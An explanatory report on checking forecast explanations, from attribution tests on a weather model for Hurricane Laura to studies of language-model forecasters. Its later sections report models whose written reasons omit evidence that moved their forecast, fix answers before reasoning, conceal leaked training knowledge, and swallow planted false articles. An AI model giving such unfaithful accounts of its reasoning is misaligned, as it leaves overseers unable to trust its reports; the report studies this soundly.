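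A test that deletes one input at a time would therefore reject the notice. But if the lender's model applied the penalty when either factor was present, deleting only one would change nothing, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither factor mattered. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose is relevant to how to treat joint effects but does not provide a rule.

These objections are convincing against a universal score but much weaker against a universal list of tests. The lending example suggests that someone has to decide what to delete and what result to expect, not that a lender could skip the deletion test. So a warning centre should always run the randomisation, rerun and deletion tests, each with a control, but set its own pass marks. Until it has run all three, the verdict is "hold".

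The pass marks can also depend on what is at stake. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes checking an explanation more strictly, and allowing less simplification, as the decision becomes more critical. A centre might accept 20 matching reruns for an explanation used in a morning briefing, but require 59 and a second replacement value for one issued with an evacuation order.

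## A hurricane forecast put through the tests

Hurricane Laura came ashore near Cameron, Louisiana, at about 06:00 UTC on 27 August 2020, with sustained winds of 150 miles per hour. It killed 47 people in the United States and Hispaniola and did $19 billion of damage in the United States, according to *Hurricane Laura*, a summary by CIRA, a satellite research institute at Colorado State University. In October 2026, Lucatelli and colleagues at ETH Zürich used the storm to demonstrate GNN-VIEW, a browser tool that helps developers explain the forecasts of graph-based weather models. They also tested the explanations by randomisation and deletion, on a model with about 4.8 million input numbers instead of four.

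### One good forecast and one bad one

The model covers the globe with grid points 1.5° apart and passes information between them along the links of a coarser mesh. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For Laura, it took the state of the atmosphere at 00:00 and 06:00 UTC and forecast the state at 12:00, six hours after landfall. Each state has 83 variables, such as temperature at a particular height, so the model had 166 input fields, each a global map of one variable at one time.

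The researchers explained two forecasts for one grid point at 31.5°N, 93.0°W. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Laura Advisory Number 30* (2020) put the storm's centre at 30.5°N, 93.4°W at 09:00 UTC, and *Hurricane Laura Advisory Number 31* (2020) put it at 31.9°N, 93.1°W at 15:00. Linear interpolation between these positions puts the centre about 40 km from the grid point at 12:00. Over those six hours the storm's winds dropped from 120 to 75 miles per hour, so the model had to forecast a sharp weakening from two states in which the storm was still near its peak.

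The model did well on temperature at 925 hPa, a pressure level somewhat less than a kilometre up, and badly on six-hour rainfall. The coarse grid probably made the rainfall results worse. Neighbouring grid points in Louisiana are 140 to 170 km apart, while the heaviest rain, 5 to 11 inches, fell in the eyewall and the main rain band, according to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane Laura*.

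Both explanations used Integrated Gradients, with the average climate as the baseline. The tool ranks the fields by attribution share, which is the sum of a field's absolute scores across its map divided by the total for all 166 fields. For temperature, the same temperature six hours earlier had by far the largest share, with its scores concentrated around the target point. For rain, the shares were fairly even. Geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) and temperature at higher altitudes ranked highest, while moisture and winds, which physically drive rainfall, ranked low or did not appear. Earlier rainfall was not in the top ten.

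These shares can mislead because they ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose one field raises a forecast by 1 unit through a single grid point, while another adds 0.02 at each of 50 points and subtracts 0.02 at each of 50 others. The second field's share is twice as large, although its contributions cancel out. A flat ranking led by fields that vary over large areas is therefore a reason to remove a whole field and see how the forecast changes.

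### Whether four steps are enough

For Integrated Gradients, a convergence check replaces reruns, because using too few steps can make the scores inaccurate. In the flood example, if the software takes the slope at the start of each of four equal steps, rain and soil wetness score 0.45 metres each instead of 0.6, and the scores add up to 1.75 of the 2.05 metres, or 85%. The scores add up to 93% with eight steps and 99% with 64.

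The weather model needed fewer steps. With four steps, the scores for Laura recovered 99.42% of the difference between the temperature forecast and its baseline, and 98.8% for rain. With 64 steps, they recovered 99.99%. The maps looked much the same, apart from slightly weaker scores in parts of the rain map. Two fields with nearly equal shares swapped places in the temperature ranking.

Laura was an easy case in this respect. Lucatelli and colleagues ran the same check on 50 forecasts drawn at random from a test period of just over a year, and on the 50 with the largest errors. They took at most ten of the second group from any one family of variables, because vertical wind high in the atmosphere would otherwise have filled much of the list. In this group, four steps recovered a median of 96%, and the gap sometimes exceeded the usual 5% limit. The researchers kept four steps as the default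 so that the tool responds quickly, but they recommend eight when it runs on a graphics processor. A warning centre that explains one forecast at a time could use 64, which takes about 16 times as much computation as four.

### Comparing the trained model with five random ones

For the randomisation test, the researchers replaced all the weights at once, which left no learned layers in place, and repeated this with five different seeds. They then compared the trained model's explanation with those of the random models, the random models' explanations with one another, and both kinds with the input.

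They used Pearson correlation for the maps because Spearman correlation, the more common choice, would have made unrelated explanations look alike. In a single forecast step, information reaches each grid point only from the surrounding region, so most of the 4.8 million scores are close to zero in any version of the model. Spearman correlation ranks the scores, so it would have shown agreement about places that hardly matter, as it did with the black pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness, since a few very large scores can determine the result. For the field rankings they used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

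For both Laura forecasts, the random models' explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's explanation. This was true of both the maps and the field rankings, so the method passes this test.

The comparison with the input was less reassuring. The attribution maps had almost no spatial similarity to the input maps, but fields with unusually large values tended to rank higher, which is partly how the program that ranks flood inputs by size would behave. The ranking might still be correct, because a field far from its average can have more influence. Randomisation can't distinguish between these two possibilities, so the researchers used deletion.

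With only five random models, the smallest possible p-value for a single forecast is 1/6, or 0.17, by the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The results were similar in both groups of 50 forecasts, which suggests that they hold for other weather and variables, but all those forecasts share one trained model and presumably the same few random ones. Another 15 random models could be made without any training, by drawing new random weights.

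### Deleting from 4.8 million inputs

Lucatelli and colleagues deleted an input by setting it to its training mean, then measured how far the forecast moved, in standard deviations of the variable being forecast. They never deleted the target variable's own value at the target point six hours earlier. The model copies this value straight into its output, so deleting it would move the forecast whatever the network had learned, and any ranking that put it first would look faithful. The test therefore gives little information about the most obvious input to the temperature forecast, and more about how the explanation ranks the other inputs.

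They ran three versions of the test:

| What they deleted | Order or measure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | Largest absolute score first | Three random orders; order of the fields' input size |
| Whole fields | Largest attribution share first | Three random orders |
| Each of the 166 fields alone | Correlation between share and change in forecast | The same correlation using input size |

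The second version matters most to readers of the tool's ranked list because it tests that list directly. In the first version, the researchers spaced the deletions logarithmically, which weights the top of the ranking heavily. The first 1,000 numbers are about 0.02% of the input but take up about 45% of the axis over which the score is averaged.

For both Laura forecasts, deleting inputs in the order of their attributions changed the forecast more than the controls did. The effect of removing a field correlated more strongly with its attribution share than with the size of its values, and the two groups of 50 forecasts supported this conclusion more strongly. Input times gradient, the tool's faster method, also did well on the randomisation and deletion tests.

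One remaining weakness is that the training mean served as both the baseline for the attributions and the replacement value for the deletions. An atmosphere with a hurricane's pressure pattern and average August winds has never existed, and if the model behaves oddly in such a state, that could affect the explanation and the test in the same way.

### Why the account of the rain is only a hypothesis

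Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that, on such a coarse grid, the model relies on correlations between rain and large-scale circulation instead of using the processes that produce rain. They rightly call this a testable hypothesis. Their experiments support a list of fields that moved the forecast. The hypothesis offers a reason why the model relied on those fields and might help explain why the forecast was wrong, but neither explanation follows from the list.

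The comparison between the two forecasts is also weaker because they differ in more than accuracy. The accurate one was for temperature and the inaccurate one was for rainfall. Temperature usually changes little in six hours, so an earlier value is a good guide to a later one, whereas rain starts and stops. The flat ranking could be typical of all this model's rainfall forecasts, including the accurate ones. Explaining a few dozen accurate rainfall forecasts would show whether Laura's pattern was unusual.

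The top ten also doesn't show that the model neglected moisture. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes how models of this kind receive each atmospheric variable at 13 pressure levels. With two input times, moisture is therefore spread over 26 fields, which could have considerable influence together even if none ranks high alone. Geopotential and temperature are spread over just as many fields and still ranked highest, so splitting can't be the whole explanation for moisture's lower ranking. The obvious experiment is to delete all the moisture fields together and compare the effect with that of deleting all the geopotential fields.

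### Small changes to the input, tested over Paris

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) repeated explanations with slightly altered inputs, which the ETH team didn't do. They used a different model and 100 episodes of intense rain over Paris in 2023. The model forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead on a 2.5 km grid, and can forecast further ahead by using each forecast as the next input. The researchers asked which parts of the west–east wind at 250 hPa, near the height of the jet stream, influenced the rain forecast for the city.

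When they added random noise to the wind map, the attributions moved. With noise below 40% of the map's range, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of the attribution map moved 10 to 15 km on average, and its peak moved further. The peak's displacement levelled off at about 32 km for forecasts one hour ahead as the noise increased, and reached 115 km for forecasts five hours ahead, while the forecast error grew by less than 1.5%.

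This is a harsher test than changing a gauge reading within its margin of error. Even the lowest noise level had a standard deviation of a tenth of the map's range, and the noise at each grid point was independent of the noise at neighbouring points, which is seldom true of real errors in a wind analysis. Essafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the noise isn't based on physics. The forecast may also have changed so little because the model hardly uses this wind when it forecasts rain an hour ahead. The attribution maps can show which parts of the wind field the model is sensitive to, but they can't show whether the wind mattered more than the other 20 variables.

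SmoothGrad averages the noisy maps point by point, so if the peak moves each time, it smears the peak out. WassersteinGrad instead treats each map as a pile of sand and looks for the pile that needs the least work to reshape into all the others:

μ* = the map μ that minimises Σ W₂²(μ, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th noisy attribution map, with signs removed and the scores scaled to add up to 1, and W₂² is the effort of moving sand, which grows with the square of the distance. Suppose one map has its peak at 0 km and another at 30 km. Averaging them gives two half-height peaks, while WassersteinGrad gives a single peak at 15 km. The single peak is tidier, but it marks a place where both original maps had zero attribution.

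To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked the top-ranked 1% to 15% of the wind map, filling the gaps from neighbouring points. At each size they checked whether the rain forecast moved further than it did, on average, for five random masks. The score is the share of sizes at which it did, so a random ranking should get roughly 0.5. To measure robustness, they used the local Lipschitz estimate. One version first scales every map to the same overall size, so that only changes in its pattern count. These are the results for three existing methods:

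| Method | Faithfulness, 1 hour | Faithfulness, 5 hours | Change in pattern × 1,000, 1 hour | Change in pattern × 1,000, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.74 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.81 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| VarGrad | 0.81 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

VarGrad scores each point by how much its gradient varies under noise. All three methods became less faithful and less stable at the longer lead time, and the instability of Integrated Gradients more than doubled.

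WassersteinGrad had the highest faithfulness at five hours, 0.762 against 0.757 for SmoothGrad, but the difference is well within the standard errors of about 0.016. The paper reports a much larger advantage in the stability of the pattern, a 21-fold improvement over SmoothGrad at one hour. However, in the paper's trials on 25 of the rainiest episodes, the recommended settings gave a stability score of 0.35 (lower is more stable), about a sixth of SmoothGrad's 2.1 on the full set. More blurring lowered the score to 0.06 and left faithfulness almost unchanged, at 0.848 instead of 0.851. Blurring can evidently make an explanation more stable without making it describe the model any better.

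The faithfulness score also records only whether the top-ranked points beat the random ones. A forecast that changes by a hundredth of a millimetre counts as much as one that changes by ten millimetres, so a score of 0.81 doesn't show that the wind was important to the rain.

None of these distances can be applied to Laura. A shift of 32 km is about 13 grid cells in the French model but only a fifth of a cell in the ETH model. If the shift depends on the number of cells rather than on kilometres, 13 cells in the ETH model would be about 2,000 km. Finding the shift for Laura would require adding realistic errors to its inputs and running the explanation again.

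### Refits nobody ran

The ETH team explained one trained model, and the Paris study also kept its model's weights fixed. Neither refitted its model, probably because of the compute required. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* reports that training comparable global models took 700 to 1,400 GPU-hours each and that this ruled out retraining them for statistical analysis. On the eight GPUs used in that paper, 20 refits would take between 10 and 21 weeks.

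As a shortcut, that paper also continued training one model and saved its weights every 100 steps. The saved versions' five-day forecasts of geopotential differed from one another by only 7% of their typical error, whereas forecasts from a well-calibrated set would differ by about as much as the error. Explanations from such similar models would probably agree too, but that agreement would be poor evidence about a model trained from scratch.

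Comparing models that already exist takes less work. The same paper reports two deterministic models trained on the same data with different mesh designs. Their errors in five-day temperature forecasts were close, at 1.57 and 1.65 degrees. GNN-VIEW accepts both designs, so a developer could use it to explain each model's forecast of Laura's rain. In a conference abstract, Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison for France, in which different trained models all drew on a wider area for variables at higher altitudes. The models shared that general pattern, but they could still rank the inputs for a single storm differently.

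### Choosing a method by its scores

A centre can choose between explanation methods before the season starts by using the procedure in *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), a guide for climate scientists. The centre decides which properties the task needs, scores each method on them, and chooses by score or rank. The properties are robustness, faithfulness, response to randomisation, complexity (whether a few features stand out) and localisation (whether the explanation falls on a region that experts expect to matter).

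Because the measures have different scales, the guide borrows the skill score from weather forecasting:

skill = (method's score − random explanation's score)/(perfect score − random explanation's score)

The deletion score is easier to interpret when rescaled so that a random explanation gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. If the best possible order counts as perfect, the flood attribution's score of 1.70 becomes (1.70 − 1.37)/(1.80 − 1.37), or 0.77.

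Bommer and colleagues tried this on two networks that identify which decade a simulated map of annual temperatures comes from. On the simpler network, every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for robustness, so robustness gave little reason to prefer one. On the other, a convolutional network, robustness varied widely between methods, so a centre can't rely on robustness scores from somebody else's model. Faithfulness was more consistent, with Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation doing best on both networks. Plain gradients and their smoothed versions did better on randomisation.

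The guide treats this as a trade-off and suggests using one method of each kind, but the trade-off is probably small. Gradients and attributions measure different things, and Binder and colleagues showed that noise alone can produce a high randomisation score. A centre would do better to use randomisation to reject methods, then compare the remaining methods on faithfulness. By that rule, Integrated Gradients was a sound choice for Laura.

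### The verdict on Laura

Applying the decision table means separating the claims that someone might make about the two forecasts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature forecast relied mainly on recent temperature nearby | Passes randomisation, convergence and deletion | Supported for this model, relative to the average climate |
| Geopotential and temperature higher up were the leading inputs to the rain forecast | Passes the same tests, but the shares are close together | Narrower claim: name the leading fields together |
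| The model neglected moisture | Nobody deleted the moisture fields as a group | Hold |
| The rain forecast failed because the coarse grid made the model rely on large-scale patterns | Nobody compared it with accurate rain forecasts or a finer grid | Hold |

The missing input check matters more for rain than for temperature. One field leads the temperature ranking by so much that small errors are unlikely to displace it, but the rain ranking is flat enough that they could easily change the order. Without refits, both supported claims apply only to the model that the researchers explained.

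The next deletion test should replace fields with something other than the training mean. An analyst could find an August morning in ERA5 with similar temperatures over Louisiana but no hurricane, copy its geopotential fields into the Laura input, and check whether this still changes the rain forecast more than copying in its moisture fields does.

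## Written reasons from language-model forecasters

A language model that forecasts floods would give its reasons in a paragraph, with no scores or maps to test. Suppose one reads five short bulletins. Four describe the readings from the flood example in words, and the fifth is a local news report that a dam upstream may release water. The model gives a 70% probability that the river will rise by more than two metres, and explains that "heavy rain is falling on saturated ground and the river is already high upstream". The bulletins and percentages are invented.

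The earlier tests need changes before they can be used on a paragraph of written reasons. The paragraph contains no scores, so a deletion test has no ranking to follow and no predicted change to check. The same prompt can also produce a different probability and different reasons on the next run, whereas the numerical flood model always gives 2.25 metres for the same inputs. The language model may rely on facts from its training, and deleting parts of the prompt doesn't remove those. Outsiders can't randomise the weights when the developer keeps them private, and doing so would reveal little anyway, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

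One remedy is to make the model put numbers on its reasons. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, have it start from a base probability and give each further factor a multiplier for the odds, p/(1 − p). Software then does the multiplication:

final odds = base odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

If floods follow 20% of similar nights, the base odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 3 for the upstream level and 2 for wet soil gives odds of 1.5, or 60%. The logarithms of these three numbers add up to the log-odds of the forecast, so this explanation has the completeness property. Only the multiplication is faithful by design, because the model may have set the 3 based on factors missing from its explanation. An analyst could test that multiplier by deleting the upstream bulletin and checking whether the forecast falls to 33%, as the multiplier implies.

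### Removing one news article at a time

In July 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and Eternis, which trains forecasting models, published a deletion test for reasons written in ordinary prose, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The model reads a question and some news articles, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a short answer and its estimated probability that the answer is right.

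The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of prompts that differed by one article. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. To measure the change in the reasoning, they compared the wording of the texts and subtracted the variation between runs of the original prompt.

If the reasoning reflected the evidence, the articles that changed the forecast most should also have changed the reasoning most, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. In 107 of the 460 pairs (23%) where the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary reruns. The invented flood forecast would be such a case if removing the dam report lowered the probability from 70% to 55% but left the paragraph unchanged.

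The 23% is less certain than it looks. With three runs per prompt, a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between runs would push about 38% of pairs past the 5-point threshold by chance, and the study found 35% past it. If chance caused some of those shifts, there would be no reason to expect the written reasoning to change with them. The measure can also miss real effects, because the probability is the model's confidence in its own answer. If a removal switched the answer from one stadium to another at the same confidence, it would count as no change. Comparing wording is also a crude way to compare reasons, since replacing "likely" with "unlikely" barely alters the text. A flood centre copying the design should run each prompt more than three times, ask a fixed yes-or-no question, and have someone list the reasons in each version.

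### Adding a false article

The researchers also did the reverse, adding one misleading article, written by another language model, to each of 489 questions. The forecast shifted towards the false evidence on 409 of them. For 12 of those questions (2.9%), none of the three runs mentioned the article. Of the 1,227 individual runs on those questions, 46 (3.8%) did not mention it.

Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing the 2.9% directly with the 23%, so the two figures do not establish that the model is more open about false evidence than about real evidence. The 2.9% is a share of questions and depends on whether the reasoning mentioned an article, while the 23% is a share of question–article pairs and depends on whether the wording changed. A planted article probably also stands out more than one of several overlapping real reports.

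The false article often changed the forecast, which is the more worrying result for a warning centre. The model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence. If someone planted a false report of a dam failure, the forecast might jump and the reasons might cite the report. As with the silted gauge, the explanation would be faithful even though the forecast was wrong.

### Checking the reasons against internal activations

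Sarfati and colleagues then looked inside the model for a record of the evidence. They used a probe, a small classifier they had trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. Across all 1,792 removals and additions, the size of the change in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the change in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of all cases, and still did so in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same.

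Comparing 0.57 with 0.22 overstates the probe's advantage, because the lower figure covers only removals. The researchers' term "lie detector" also seems too strong, since the probe tracks how confident the model is and can't identify which article is responsible. An analyst who has just deleted the dam report already knows that the forecast moved, so the probe is more useful as a second measurement of that movement. If both measurements come from the same runs, though, chance variation could affect both. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a centre that rents a commercial model won't usually have.

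In a separate experiment with a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section into the prompt, which forced the model to answer immediately. On 67% of 302 test questions, the immediate answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

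So the model had largely fixed its forecast before it wrote any reasons. It is therefore risky to read the reasons as a record of how the model reached the forecast, but they could still be correct. If rain and wet soil drove the immediate answer, a later paragraph that names them is faithful.

These results may not hold for other models or other kinds of questions. The removal and probe results come from one small model trained specifically to forecast, and the result about early answers comes from a larger model in the same family. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, and they may describe their evidence more accurately or just write more convincingly. The questions were about news events, and none involved gauge readings or patient data. A centre would have to repeat the removal test on its own model and bulletins.

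### Reasons that help people predict the model

Five months earlier, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had reached a more favourable conclusion about 18 other models. It starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The researchers gave each model short descriptions of patients, employees or moral dilemmas, and asked for a yes-or-no style answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The similar cases for patients and employees came from real datasets, which avoids the impossible records that deletion can create.

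The researchers measured the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportional fall in errors, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of a third. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model. It varied more between topics, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

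Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

This result is compatible with the one from Goodfire and Eternis, because Mayne and colleagues measured how useful explanations are on average, while Sarfati and colleagues looked for individual influences that were missing. Both results can apply to the same explanation. If the flood forecaster cites "heavy rain on saturated ground", an observer can better guess that it would give a lower probability on dry soil, even though the explanation leaves out the dam report that added 15 percentage points. Even the best gain left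 nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors in place, so the explanations could still have left out many influences.

The tasks also differed. A patient description has perhaps ten features, and one sentence can cover those that matter, whereas a news forecast may depend on details scattered over several articles. Model size explains the difference in results less well. Explanations became more useful with size in the Qwen 3 family, from which Eternis built its 8B model, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

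### Knowledge that never appears in the reasons

A centre would naturally use past storms to test explanations before the flood season. This is a problem with a language model, because its training data may include how those storms ended.

Developers sometimes try to prevent this by telling the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that instruction on nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that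 advantage.

About 99% of the models' reasoning texts contained no explicit reference to anything after the cutoff date. Models trained specifically to reason made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger remaining advantage, 0.097 on the Brier score compared with 0.067.

Human forecasters scored about the same on the older questions (0.232) as on the newer ones (0.243), which suggests that the older questions were not much easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have seen in training, so leaked knowledge is the best explanation.

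If a model remembered the outcome, every bulletin would look irrelevant in a deletion test. The probability would stay at 95% whatever the analyst removed, even though the model's written reasons discussed the rain. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, found something close to this when four models forecast whether 675 cancer trials would run to completion. The models ranked the trials almost as well from the title and registry number alone as from the full record without enrolment figures, with a difference in AUROC of at most 0.016. Given only the design, they could name the exact registry number of 43% to 69% of the trials.

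Recall explained only part of the models' accuracy. On 136 trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training data did, the four models still had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, dropped from 0.90 on the older trials to 0.72 on these. A flood centre therefore needs storms from after the model's cutoff to test the model's explanations fairly. It can also give the model only the river and date, and discard any storm whose outcome the model can supply.

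*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a more detailed check that splits the written reasons into claims, dates each one, and uses Shapley values to estimate how much each contributed to the forecast. The check can show that a forecast relied on a claim nobody could have made at the time. But it can only score claims that appear in the text, so the clean texts in Li's study would pass even though their forecasts had benefited from leaked outcomes.

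### Rerunning, rewording and reordering

For a language model, the analyst has to check the forecast's stability as well as the reasons given for it. Sarfati and colleagues ran the 8B model ten times on each of 296 questions at ten settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% at the lowest setting to 30% at the highest. Average confidence stayed near 50% throughout, so a centre that recorded only the probability would have missed how often the answer changed.

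Aggregate figures can make forecasts look steadier than they are. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, with about 96% of the variance coming from differences between responses and only 4% from reruns. If a flood centre's forecasts had the same split and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between nights, reruns on the same night would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Removing one bulletin could easily change the forecast by less than that.

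Rewording the prompt serves the same purpose as slightly changing a gauge reading. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave five models three rewordings of the same forecasting instructions on 100 events. Each model's Brier score changed by about 0.01 or less. But an average score can stay the same while individual forecasts move in opposite directions, and the comparison didn't cover the models' reasons. An analyst could test those by listing the reasons from 20 runs and counting how often each one appears, much like counting how often an input ranks in the top three.

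Another check would be to reorder the bulletins, since their order shouldn't matter. None of these studies tried this, so the suggestion rests only on an analogy with the numerical stability check. Reordering would also help in interpreting deletions. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article, they renumbered the rest, so the new positions may have caused part of the change in the forecast.

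### A substitute for randomisation

Instead of randomising the weights, an analyst can ask whether the same paragraph would appear without the evidence, or for a different forecast.

To test the first, the analyst removes all five bulletins and asks for a forecast and reasons again. If the model still cites "heavy rain on saturated ground", it didn't get that reason from tonight's bulletins. To test the second, the analyst tells the model that it forecast 20% and asks it to explain why. A convincing answer proves nothing, because a good writer can argue either side. But if the model gives the same reasons for 20% as for 70%, those reasons can't explain why it chose one over the other. Both checks are analogies to comparisons by Yang and Fezzi of forecasts with and without evidence, neither of which covered the reasons.

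In the closest check that researchers have run, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations gave a larger gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models know something about their own workings. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap. Most of what the predictors learned was apparently how any capable model would approach the case, which is weak evidence about the particular model in use.

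An analyst who can edit the reasoning before the model finishes can test a single step. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses artificial tasks to show that this is necessary because a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model used it or wrote it to fit an answer it already had. If the analyst changes "the river is already high upstream" to "the river is normal upstream" and the model still answers 70%, it probably took the upstream level directly from the bulletin or didn't use it at all.

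| Numerical test | Version for written reasons | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove one article and compare both the forecast and the reasons | Tested on a forecaster |
| Insertion | Add a false article and see whether the reasons mention it | Tested on a forecaster |
| Rerun | Run the same prompt many times and count each reason | Tested for forecasts; counting reasons is an analogy |
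| Small input change | Reword the prompt or reorder the articles | Rewording tested for forecasts; reordering is an analogy |
| Randomisation | Swap in another model's reasons | Tested on yes-or-no tasks |
| Randomisation | Ask for reasons with no evidence, or for a different forecast | Analogy |

### Why a judge's score measures plausibility

All of these experiments take many runs. A less demanding option is to have another language model rate the reasons, as Yang and colleagues did for Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets. Their judge scored each forecast's reasoning from 1 to 5 on its choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis, link to the final probability and treatment of uncertainty. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68. When people rated 170 of the same texts without seeing the judge's scores, their ratings differed from the judge's by only 0.42 points on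 average.

That agreement shows that the judge's ratings reflect human preferences. Neither the judge nor the people removed an article or looked at how the model responded, so their ratings measured plausibility, or how convincing the text was. When the researchers asked the models for more structured reasoning, the forecasts scored about the same. The researchers suggest that the structure served mainly as a summary.

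High ratings may still be related to accuracy. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a language model's ratings of tournament forecasters' reasons had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy when averaged for each forecaster, but only 0.19 for single forecasts. A centre could use such ratings to choose between forecasters, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular forecast is accurate. Neither correlation measures faithfulness.

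Judges also make mistakes when assessing written reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) deletes steps from sound chains of reasoning and finds that judges overestimate how complete the remainder is. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) finds that fluent reasoning leads weak judges to accept wrong answers, and that well-written but misleading reasoning can fool strong judges too.

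A centre that wants to use a judge can at least run a control, mixing the forecaster's own reasons with reasons another model wrote for the same forecast, without telling the judge which are which. If the judge rates both equally highly, its score can't be evidence of how the forecaster reached 70%.

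## What may be reported after the tests

An explanation that passes randomisation, reruns and deletion depends on what the model learned, comes out the same each time, and ranks highly the inputs whose removal moves the forecast. A reporter can easily write more than that without noticing. None of the following sentences would have support from the tests, even after three clean passes:

| Sentence to keep out of the report | What the tests leave open |
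|---|---|
| "If the river upstream rises further, the forecast will rise too." | The tests compared tonight with a quiet day and never tried a slightly higher river. |
| "The model doesn't use anything else." | An input at its baseline value scores 0 tonight, however much it matters on other nights. |
| "Low air pressure is a warning sign for floods here." | An input can improve a forecast without having any relation to floods. |
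| "The rain is making the river rise." | The tests examined the model. Nobody examined the river. |
| "The reasons check out, so the forecast is sound." | An explanation can be faithful to a bad forecast. |
| "Rain on wet soil is the main driver of floods in this town." | The tests covered one model on one night, and an equally accurate refit may rely on other inputs. |

### What the scores leave open about the next reading

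Suppose a river model had only one input, the upstream level U, and forecast a rise of 0.2 + 0.9U metres. A second model forecasts 0.2 + 0.9U + 2U(1 − U). Both give 0.2 metres on a quiet day, when U = 0, and 1.1 metres tonight, when U = 1. Any method with the completeness property must give the upstream level a score of 0.9 metres in both models, since it is the only input and must account for the whole difference. But if U goes up from 1 to 1.1, the first model's forecast rises by 9 centimetres and the second's falls by 13. Deleting the input doesn't distinguish the models either, because setting U to 0 lowers both forecasts by 0.9 metres.

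Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), prove a general version of this. Their theorem has three conditions. The method must be complete and also linear, meaning that its explanation of two models added together is the sum of its explanations of each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP qualify. The set of models under consideration must be moderately rich, as neural networks easily are. And the question must be about how the model behaves around the input, such as whether the forecast would rise with the river. An analyst then tries to answer yes or no from the scores alone. If sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes and specificity the chance of a correct no, each for the least favourable model, then

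sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients because that method has a small set of reasonable properties. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can have all of those properties at once, which is a different claim. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing a score by the distance the input has moved gives the slope everywhere. It also doesn't affect what the scores measure by construction, such as how far tonight's forecast is from the quiet-day forecast.

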